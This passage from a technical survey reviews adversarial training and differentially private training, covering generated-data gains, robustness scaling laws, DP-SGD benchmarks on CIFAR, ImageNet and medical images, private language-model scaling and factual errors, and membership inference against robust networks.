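These tests only used images that already had labels, with the labels hidden. To get new images, both groups turned to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web search, of which CIFAR-10 is a small hand-labelled part. Carmon and colleagues selected the 500,000 images that a classifier scored as most likely to belong to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With these images, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without extra data, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Adding the same images to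 ordinary training improved clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%.

This comparison is good evidence for the warning that adversarial training needs more data, since the robust network gained seven points from the same images that gave the ordinary one less than half a point. But the ordinary network had little left to gain. The extra images removed about 16% of the robust network's errors and 10% of the ordinary network's, a much smaller difference.

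The number of useful images was limited. Uesato and colleagues got 53.4% robust accuracy with 200,000 images from the same collection but only 49.0% with 500,000, and clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute the drop to images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon's group had trained the classifier that selected its images to recognise such images as an eleventh class, which may explain why using 500,000 helped in its experiment but not in Uesato's. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) selected images more carefully and reports a gain of 1.8 points from increasing their number from 200,000 to 500,000, with no further gain from using a million. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

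### Generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the web pictures with artificial ones. They generated these with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled its output with an ordinary classifier, then ran adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images. With 100 million generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1% robust accuracy. The same design had reached 57.1% without extra data and 65.9% with real extra pictures.

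Surprisingly, the generated images help even though the generator learned only from the same 50,000 images. They help because adversarial training leaves much of the information in those images unused. It makes the network's predictions stable around the 50,000 points, but a large network can be stable there without being stable anywhere else. The generator produces new points where real images might plausibly lie, and the ordinary classifier, which is right on 95.7% of test images, labels them. Adversarial training then has to make the network stable around these points too.

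Gowal and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a network of unlimited capacity. Such a network becomes as robust from generated images as from real ones on three conditions:

- The labelling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- The generator has some chance of producing an image near any realistic one.
- The generator never happens to produce an adversarial example for the labelling classifier.

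Generated images can improve robustness even if most of them don't look real. To test an extreme case, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew images from it. These images were extremely blurry, but making them a fifth of every training batch still added 0.9 percentage points of robust accuracy. The labels can be imperfect too. When the classifier that labelled the images was right only 74.5% of the time, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

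Real networks have limited capacity, so realistic images help them more. With a million generated images, the same network reached between 55.5% and 60.7% depending on the generator, and the diffusion model was the best of the four that Gowal's group compared. It was better than StyleGAN2, even though StyleGAN2's images scored closer to real ones on the usual measure of image quality. StyleGAN2's images lay slightly closer to the training images than to the test images, a sign that it had memorised some of the training set. Blending pairs of training images failed because the blends were even closer to the training set, with 90% having a training image as their nearest neighbour. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise found that, of three generators, only a diffusion model produced images that prevented robust overfitting.

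Images generated from the training set can add nine points of robust accuracy, so part of the apparent data shortage came from the training method rather than a lack of information, as the theory had suggested it might. Two results limit this conclusion. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Gowal's group used a generator trained on all of ImageNet, so the five-point gain there relied on outside data. On ImageNet itself, which has over a million real training images, generated images added only 0.9 points.

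In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model with nearly the same procedure. They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the training length fixed. The table gives their results for a WideResNet-28-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy at the end |
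|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% | 85.5% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% | 87.5% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 89.5% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 90.6% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% | 90.9% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% | 91.2% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images, ten times the size of the original training set. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. The small gains beyond one million images are weak evidence about the value of larger sets, because each run processed only 20 million images in total, so most of a 50-million-image set went unused. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was also too small to benefit. When they trained the same design six times as long on 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.8% to 67.3%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million images reached 70.7% robust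 and 93.3% clean accuracy, making it the first network to pass 70% and 90% respectively without outside data.

### How robust accuracy scales

To test how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. With few exceptions, they trained a network on each image only once. They also varied image quality by changing the generator or shortening its noise removal. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that would be 0 for a perfect generator. The FIDs of their sets ranged from 1.65 to 35.5.

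To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images (a TRADES loss, which also counts errors on clean images):

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

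B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images raise E, so the network levels off at a higher loss. They also lower B, so adding more of them makes less difference. Robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss.

For a network of 316 million parameters and images with an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 65% with 10 million images, 71% with 100 million and 74% with a billion. The first tenfold increase adds nearly six points and the second just over three. With unlimited images of this quality and a network of unlimited size, accuracy would level off at about 84%, or about 90% if the images were perfect.

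The fits indicated that earlier record holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Using the same computation as Wang's best network, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and its robust accuracy was almost a percentage point higher, at 71.6%. They then trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, mixing in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

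They estimate that human-level robustness, which they put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is several hundred million times the computation behind their record, and 25,000 of the best processors of 2024 would need 3,000 years to do it. An extrapolation that long can easily be wrong. A second version of their formula has E = 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the limit at about 87% instead of 90%. Both versions also assume the same kind of network and training method throughout, so the estimate does not apply to better methods. It is still a good reason not to rely on scale alone.

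### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

The predicted limit may be below 100% because the formula is flawed or because some altered images are impossible to classify. To find out which, three members of Bartoldson's group classified the altered versions of the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that the group's best network got wrong under AutoAttack. They were right on about 64% of them on average. If they would also have recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

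The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A picture of a horse, for instance, now looked like a different animal. The others had become too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%, and the estimate for people was 96.5%.

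The match between 90.5% and the predicted limit may be partly luck, because the sample was only three people from one research team and the attack targeted the network rather than them. But the invalid images can be inspected directly, and they contradict Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption that people classify altered images as accurately as the originals. At ρ = 8, an attack on a highly robust network can change what a picture shows. Yang and colleagues measured wide distances between training images of different classes, but this does not rule out such changes, because an altered image can look like a bird without being close to any bird in the training set.

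The attack used in training can have the same effect. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step training attack. Adversarial training would still use the label "horse", so the model may learn from some wrong labels, which could explain part of the loss in clean accuracy.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training report clean accuracy but seldom include an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 186 models in four categories of RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. It gives the difference between each model's clean accuracy and several reference figures for ordinary models. One reference is the best ordinary classifier on record. Another is an ordinary network of the same design, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial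 training. In the second CIFAR-10 row below, the limit of 0.5 applies to the length of the alteration, as in PixelDP. In the other rows, the limit applies to the change in each pixel value.

| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same design, all matches | Gap to same design, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
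| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ρ = 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ρ = 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gaps are in percentage points. When nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same design, Bunzel used one with a related design. For example, he compared robust WideResNet-70-16 models with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. Of the 184 comparisons, 94 use such proxies, and all 94 are on the two CIFAR datasets.

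The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, but the 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 look too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and its stated gap of 20.21 points implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the accuracy Bunzel gives for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The column with exact matches avoids this problem and shows an average loss of 4 to 14 points. The ImageNet figure may be too low, since its references use the original training recipes rather than the improved ones now available.

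These averages also include many old models, and the accuracy loss has since shrunk. A WideResNet-28-10 trained normally gets 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training on the original images alone lowered this by more than 11 points. The loss was about 5 points with a million generated images added, and 3.6 points with 20 million and much longer training. On CIFAR-100, their best result for this design was still about 8 points below the normally trained network.

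Adversarial training reduces accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 more than half of the original drop came from limited data and training, as Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation predicts. The experiments don't show whether more data and training would also recover the last few percentage points, or whether those points depend on the faint patterns that, according to Tsipras and colleagues, a robust network has to ignore.

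A developer can also trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy by changing the weight TRADES gives to stable predictions. With a million generated images, raising this weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4%. Higher weights reduced clean accuracy further without improving robustness.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 tables has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. This 2024 model by Amini and colleagues uses the same network design as the record model of Bartoldson's group, with a step added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The best ImageNet model, from the same team, has 62.1% robust accuracy at ρ = 4. Its clean accuracy is 78.8%, 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

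### The cost in computation

Generated images cost no labelling effort, but a network has to train on them, and adversarial training makes every step expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the work in forward passes, where one pass is the computation needed to classify an image once. An ordinary training step takes about three: one to compute the prediction and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the parameters. A step of adversarial training with TRADES and a ten-move attack takes about 27:

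- 20 for the attack, because each move needs a prediction and a gradient for the image
- 1 to get the prediction on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison
- 2 to compute the loss on the clean and altered images
- 4 to compute the gradient for the parameters from both

That is nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training, and longer training multiplies it. Rice's runs made about 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which amounts to processing 10 million images. The record run processed 500 million. It therefore took roughly 450 times as much computation as 200 passes of ordinary training with the same network, not counting the computation used to generate 300 million images.

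An adversarially trained network classifies images as fast as an ordinary network of the same size, whereas a PixelDP network is slower. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller network for longer. According to the scaling formula, a network half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

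## Benchmark experiments on differential privacy

An ordinary network classifies more than 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When trained with DP on only the 50,000 private training images, the same network design classifies 81% correctly at ε = 8 and 56% at ε = 1. For comparison, adversarial training on the original images alone lowered clean accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Developers can recover much of the accuracy lost to privacy by using more computation, more data or pretraining on public images. Public pretraining recovers the most, but it works less reliably when the private images look different from the public ones.

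### Accuracy at different privacy budgets

The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for private networks with different starting points. The first and last rows come from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), in which De, Berrada and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for standard image classifiers. The handcrafted features are fixed image filters that Tramèr and Boneh used in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020). The third row comes from *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023), in which Tang, Panda and colleagues first trained the network on computer-generated random patterns.

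| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 56.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Handcrafted features | 60.3% | 67.2% | – | – |
| Pretraining on random patterns | 72.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet photographs | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

De and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning their settings on the private images, so the true privacy budgets are somewhat larger than stated.

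Results for a smaller network, WideResNet-16-4, show the effects of clipping and noise separately. Its accuracy is over 94% with ordinary training and 88.9% with clipping but no noise. With both clipping and noise, its accuracy is 79.5% at ε = 8 and 56.8% at ε = 1. Clipping, together with the other changes DP-SGD requires, therefore lowers accuracy by about 5 points. Noise lowers it by a further 9 points at ε = 8 and 32 points at ε = 1.

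ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder. De's group reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without outside data, and Sander and colleagues raised this to 39.2% in 2023. In *DP-MicroAdam*, Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) reached 38.1% and still called 39.2% the state of the art, but they overlooked the 39.39% that Tang and colleagues had obtained by training only a final layer on top of a network pretrained on synthetic images. The best non-private model trained only on ImageNet gets at least 86.7%, so the best private one makes more than four times as many errors.

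Higher accuracy can also come with weaker privacy protection. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reported 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8, without pretraining. The method protects the images but not the labels. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues argue that labels are sometimes already public. In a medical dataset, however, the label may be the diagnosis, which is often what a patient most wants to keep private.

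Even the protection of the images is doubtful. The method randomises the class probabilities that the network predicts for each training image, then computes gradients from them without clipping or further noise. Rao and colleagues assume that this computation does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because DP allows any further processing of a private result. That rule holds only if the processing does not use the private data again, but computing the gradients uses the images again. The gradient for the first layer, for example, is the product of an error signal and the pixel values of the image. Until someone closes this gap in the proof, the stated ε is not comparable with the figures in the table.

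### Better training settings

In 2022, the best published CIFAR-10 accuracy at around ε = 8 without outside data was 71.7%. De and colleagues raised it by nearly ten points without changing the privacy guarantee. They started from a standard 40-layer network and added one technique at a time, measuring accuracy on 5,000 images set aside from the training set:

| Technique added | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
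|---|---|
| None (batches of 256) | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 versions of each image | 78.4% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% |

Group normalisation rescales the network's internal signals separately for each image. It replaces batch normalisation, which mixes information across images and so invalidates the privacy proof. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. Weight standardisation rescales the parameters of each filter, which makes training more stable.

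The seven-point gain from extra versions of each image depends on averaging their gradients before clipping. Ordinary training often crops or flips an image at random each time it comes up, but in DP-SGD this lowered accuracy, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. De's group instead computed gradients for 16 random versions of an image and clipped their average. Each image still contributes one gradient no longer than the clipping threshold, so the noise does not have to increase. Parameter averaging uses no extra privacy budget either, because the proof already assumes that the attacker sees the parameters after every update.

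In these experiments, the 40-layer network was more accurate than the 16-layer one at every privacy budget tested except ε = 1. Many researchers had expected large networks to do badly under DP because the total length of the noise vector grows with the number of parameters.

The techniques take a lot of computation. For their best CIFAR-10 result, De and colleagues used batches of 16,384 images with 32 versions of each, or about 524,000 gradients per update. Handling each example's gradient separately slows training further. Tang and colleagues report that one private run of the 16-layer network takes about 5.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. A full private run on ImageNet took four days on 32 of these processors. Training only the final layer took 320 minutes on one processor, not counting the pretraining.

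The added noise also makes results vary between runs, so it is easy to mistake luck for progress. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated experiments from 11 papers that each claimed a new best method for private image classification. Their results were consistent with all 11, but only seven methods achieved their full claimed improvement on other datasets or networks. The papers whose methods fell short had often tested few tasks, reported a single run, or not checked which part of the method produced the gain.

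### Better features or more private data

A private network has to learn from few, noisy updates, so it benefits from not having to learn basic visual features. Tramèr and Boneh used a ScatterNet, whose fixed filters detect edges and textures, and trained only a small classifier on its output. This model was more accurate than a deep network trained from scratch, even when the classifier had more parameters to train. They found that a deep network needed about ten times as much private data to outperform it.

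The better training settings in De et al. have since reduced that advantage. At ε = 3, their deep network reaches 70.7% accuracy and the ScatterNet classifier 69.3%. The ScatterNet classifier is still ahead at ε = 1, but its fixed filters limit it to about 74% even without privacy.

Results on CIFAR-100 also show how much private training depends on data. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, but only 500 per class instead of 5,000. With De's method and the 16-layer network, accuracy is 66.7% with clipping alone and 44.2% at ε = 8. The noise lowers accuracy by 22.5 points, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may come from the settings, which Tang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10.

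Tang's pretraining on random patterns gives a network useful features without any real photographs. In an early test, it improved accuracy by 2.7 points without noise and by 12.5 points at ε = 1. Since the final layer has few parameters, training only that layer adds little total noise. Tang and colleagues therefore used a small part of the privacy budget on the final layer and the rest on the whole network. Training the final layer alone gave 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, slightly more than De's network gets at ε = 1.

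### Public pretraining

Pretraining on real photographs helps much more. In experiments by De and colleagues, lowering ε from 8 to 1 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by only two percentage points for a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 25 for a network trained from random parameters.

A network pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of four billion labelled images, and then trained privately on ImageNet reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8, 84.4% at ε = 1 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5. The network trained privately from scratch had reached 32.4%. Without privacy, the same pretrained network reached 88.5%, so privacy at ε = 8 lowered its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

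These results support the claim that more data can make up for accuracy lost to privacy, but the extra data are other people's images, which DP does not protect. In this literature, "public" only means that the developer treats the data as not needing protection, and JFT-4B, for example, is not available to the public.

The main objection in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) is that a model can memorise and leak its pretraining data even if every later step is private. That data may include details that people posted for a narrow purpose, such as an email address on a research paper, or that someone else posted without their knowledge. If the model leaks these details, the developer can only reply that they were not in the dataset that differential privacy (DP) protected. Tramèr and colleagues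 argue that calling such models private could undermine public trust in DP.

They also doubt that the benchmarks measure private learning. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are also ImageNet classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before it sees any private image. Sensitive data, such as medical scans, may be rare on the web. Third, they object that the largest pretrained models do not fit on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their private data to a company's servers, where DP in training does not protect it.

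One response is to pretrain on data that cannot harm anyone. Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have consented. Pretraining on Tang's random patterns is another option, but it loses much of the benefit. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 is 72.3%, compared with 94.7% for ImageNet pretraining, although the network designs also differ. Tramèr and colleagues also note that interest in small models that run on users' own devices has grown since they first raised the problem of model size.

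### Medical images

Experiments on medical images vary widely in how much public pretraining helps with unfamiliar private data. In *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, a 2025 paper, a pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a classifier then learns from private synthetic versions of these lists. On CAMELYON17, a set of tissue images unlike the network's pretraining data, the classifier reached 93.1% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 95.7% without privacy.

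Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested private training on chest X-rays (CheXpert, 224,316 images) and photographs of the retina (EyePACS, 35,126 training images). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

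On EyePACS at ε = 8, the best network without outside data reached 67.4%, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 80.8%. On CheXpert at ε = 1, the scores were 78.2% and 78.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet helped a lot on EyePACS's retinal images but hardly at all on CheXpert's X-rays at that budget. A large model trained on web images and captions, with no private training, was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 but scored 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS, which is close to guessing.

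Mokhtari's group also repeated De's sequence of techniques at ε = 3. Normalisation improved nearly every model, but the others gave mixed results:

- Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. EyePACS has about a sixth as many images, so with a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches left too few updates.
- Extra versions of each image generally helped on CheXpert and hurt on EyePACS.
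- Parameter averaging helped only occasionally.

They conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. But they also used different models from De's, mainly ScatterNets and small classifiers on top of pretrained networks. With a ScatterNet, the techniques that followed normalisation did not help on CIFAR-10 either, where accuracy went from 68.3% to 68.1%. On CheXpert the same sequence raised the score from 81.0% to 82.2%. How well some of the techniques work may therefore depend more on the type of network than on the type of image.

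The choice of pretraining data matters a great deal for medical images. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares networks pretrained on ImageNet, on a much broader set of images (DINOv3), and on hospital images from a collection called MIMIC:

| Pretraining | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε ≈ 8 | AUC at ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
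| DINOv3 | 89.5% | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| MIMIC | 90.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |

The three starting points perform almost equally well without privacy, but with privacy the network pretrained on medical images is 8 to 9 points better. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its tests on five sets of chest X-rays, networks with random starting parameters scored 50% to 57% at budgets up to ε = 9, while networks pretrained on ImageNet scored 59% to 79%. However, Mokhtari's ScatterNet scored well above 50% on X-rays without pretraining.

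The MIMIC result partly addresses the objection about unfamiliar data but strengthens the one about privacy. The most useful "public" data for a hospital comes from other hospitals' patients. Tramèr and colleagues mention MIMIC as an example of sensitive data released for research. A hospital that pretrains on such data protects its own patients with DP, but not the patients in the earlier dataset.

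### Uneven losses across groups

Average accuracy can hide large losses for some people. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for groups with few training examples. Their gender classifier was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and training it with DP-SGD widened the gap. They found the same pattern in other image tasks and in text sentiment classification.

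The paper attributes the larger accuracy loss in small groups to clipping and noise together. Examples from a small group tend to have larger gradients, because the model fits them less well, so clipping reduces their influence the most. The noise then hides what remains, since few other examples have gradients in the same direction. This agrees with the earlier averaging example and with Feldman's theory of rare cases.

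Later work suggests that the gap is not inevitable. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada et al., 2023) reports that private medical classifiers trained from networks pretrained on public images came within a few points of the best non-private ones, and that the differences between demographic groups were no larger than in non-private models. A plausible reason is that a pretrained network already has the features it needs to recognise unusual cases, so it depends less on the few private examples of them. Pretraining would not help a group that is also rare or badly represented in the public data, so developers still need to measure accuracy for each group.

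### Scaling laws for private language models

Larger datasets, more computation and a larger ε can all reduce the harm from noise, but only within limits. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words, to find those limits for language models. The models had 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, and each person in the data contributed one sequence of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

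The most important quantity in McKenna and colleagues' analysis is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, it is σ/L, where L is the batch size. They trained each model at up to 18 values of this ratio, always with batches of 1,024, then calculated which combinations of dataset size, batch size and ε would produce each value. This let them estimate the loss for many settings without a separate training run for each, although they acknowledge that the method may underestimate the benefit of large batches.

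The ratio σ/L depends on the batch size L, the number of people N, the number of updates T and the privacy budget ε. When a batch is a tiny share of the dataset, σ is already close to the lowest value that gives useful privacy, so doubling the batch size nearly halves the ratio, while doubling N hardly changes it. When a batch is a large share of the dataset, each person takes part in many updates and σ has to grow in proportion to L, so the ratio falls only with more people, a larger ε or fewer updates.

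The batch size at which this change happens grows roughly in proportion to N√(ε/T). Doubling the number of people or quadrupling ε therefore doubles the largest useful batch. Extra data and extra computation work best together, because a larger dataset allows larger batches, which require more computation.

More computation keeps improving a language model trained without differential privacy as long as the developer also has more data, but it eventually stops helping when the model is trained privately on a fixed dataset. For 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put this point at around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee.

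Private training also works best with much smaller models. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The usual rule for non-private training is 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeated passes, but at privacy budgets between ε = 1 and ε = 10 the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. A developer who copies the usual non-private settings therefore wastes most of the computation. In one comparison, a well-chosen private configuration matched the best standard one with a fifth of the operations, and in others it needed less than a hundredth.

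McKenna and colleagues estimate that, at ε ≈ 10, a private model with one billion parameters would ideally need data from about one billion people and about 10²³ operations. By the non-private rules, about two billion examples would be enough for a model with 20 billion parameters. DP therefore requires about ten times as many examples per parameter, even with a generous privacy budget. These figures come from one type of model trained from scratch, and the researchers leave private fine-tuning of pretrained language models to future work.

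### Private training and factual errors

The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses missing words, but a model can improve at this without becoming more accurate about facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested factual accuracy directly. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included articles on science and AI written after the model's original training data had been collected. The model then had to write an article from its title alone. An automatic checker split each answer into single claims and compared them with the real article. The table gives the average share of claims that were correct:

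| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the score on AI articles by nearly five points. With differential privacy at ε = 16, the improvement was less than one point, and at ε = 8 the score was slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though that difference may be due to chance. Human raters also found more errors in the private model's articles, including ones the checker had scored highly. Yet the private model often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, so a developer who looked only at perplexity could miss the drop in quality.

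DP is meant to cause some loss of facts, since a model that could reliably repeat a fact found in only one record would reveal that record. But the private models wrote false statements in place of these facts instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely.

Facts that appear in many records should be easier to learn, so they also varied the number of repetitions. They trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60. These thresholds probably overstate the problem for large datasets, because each pass contained only 580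 examples. A larger dataset would allow larger batches, with less noise in the average gradient.

Private pretraining had a similar effect. Google trained VaultGemma with DP from the start, and 43.2% of its claims about AI topics were correct, compared with 51.9% for a similar non-private model. But private fine-tuning did not significantly change how accurately GPT-J wrote about topics from its original, non-private training. A developer can therefore fine-tune privately without losing much of the model's existing knowledge, but the model will probably not learn many new facts from the private data.

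## Experiments that combine the two methods

Adversarial training usually makes it easier to identify the records a network was trained on. Differentially private training does not reliably make a network harder to fool, and with some settings it makes the network much easier to fool. A developer who needs both protections therefore has to combine the two methods in one training run. Combining them does not have to weaken the privacy guarantee, but robust accuracy is lower than with adversarial training alone.

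### Membership inference against robust networks

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against adversarial examples. Three were forms of adversarial training: the standard PGD method, TRADES, and a distributional version that penalises large alterations instead of forbidding them. The other three were verifiable defences, which minimise a proven upper bound on the loss within the radius. They used photographs of 38 people's faces, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

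Their basic attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the network's confidence in the record's correct label is above a threshold. Half of the tested records came from the training set, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. They also devised an attack that first alters the record with PGD and then uses the network's confidence on the altered version. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ρ = 8.

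| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Membership attack, clean record | Membership attack, altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Distributional version | 90.1% | 25.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

All six defences increased the leak. The margin over guessing grew by a factor of up to 3.5 on CIFAR-10, 2 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.5 on the faces. On Fashion-MNIST the basic attack showed hardly any increase (from 57.1% to at most 58.3%), while the new attack reached 64.5%, so a test with only the basic attack would have missed most of the increase. These figures slightly overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the tested records.

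Robust overfitting explains most of the leak. The PGD network correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network classifies an altered image correctly would be right for 96% of members and 53% of non-members. That gives an overall accuracy of 74.7%, within one percentage point of the best result in the table.

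Song and colleagues attribute this gap to the influence of individual training records. Ordinary training fits the network at each training point, while adversarial training makes the prediction constant in a region around that point, so each record has more influence on the network's behaviour. Predictions are less constant around new images, and the attacker exploits this difference.

If this explanation is right, anything that reduces robust overfitting should also reduce the leak. The networks in this experiment were trained before early stopping became a standard remedy and before generated images came into use, so current robust networks may leak less. Generated images carry their own risk, however, because a generator trained on private images can memorise them.

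### When adversarial training leaks less

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can either increase or decrease the leak. The proof uses a linear classifier and a version of the Gaussian model in which every coordinate of an input has mean yμ and standard deviation σ. The measure of leakage is the loss gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the n training examples. From Hayes's two formulas, the loss gap with adversarial training, divided by the gap with ordinary training, is

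exp(−nρ(ρ + 2μ)/(2σ²)) + exp(−nρ(ρ − 2μ)/(2σ²)) − 1

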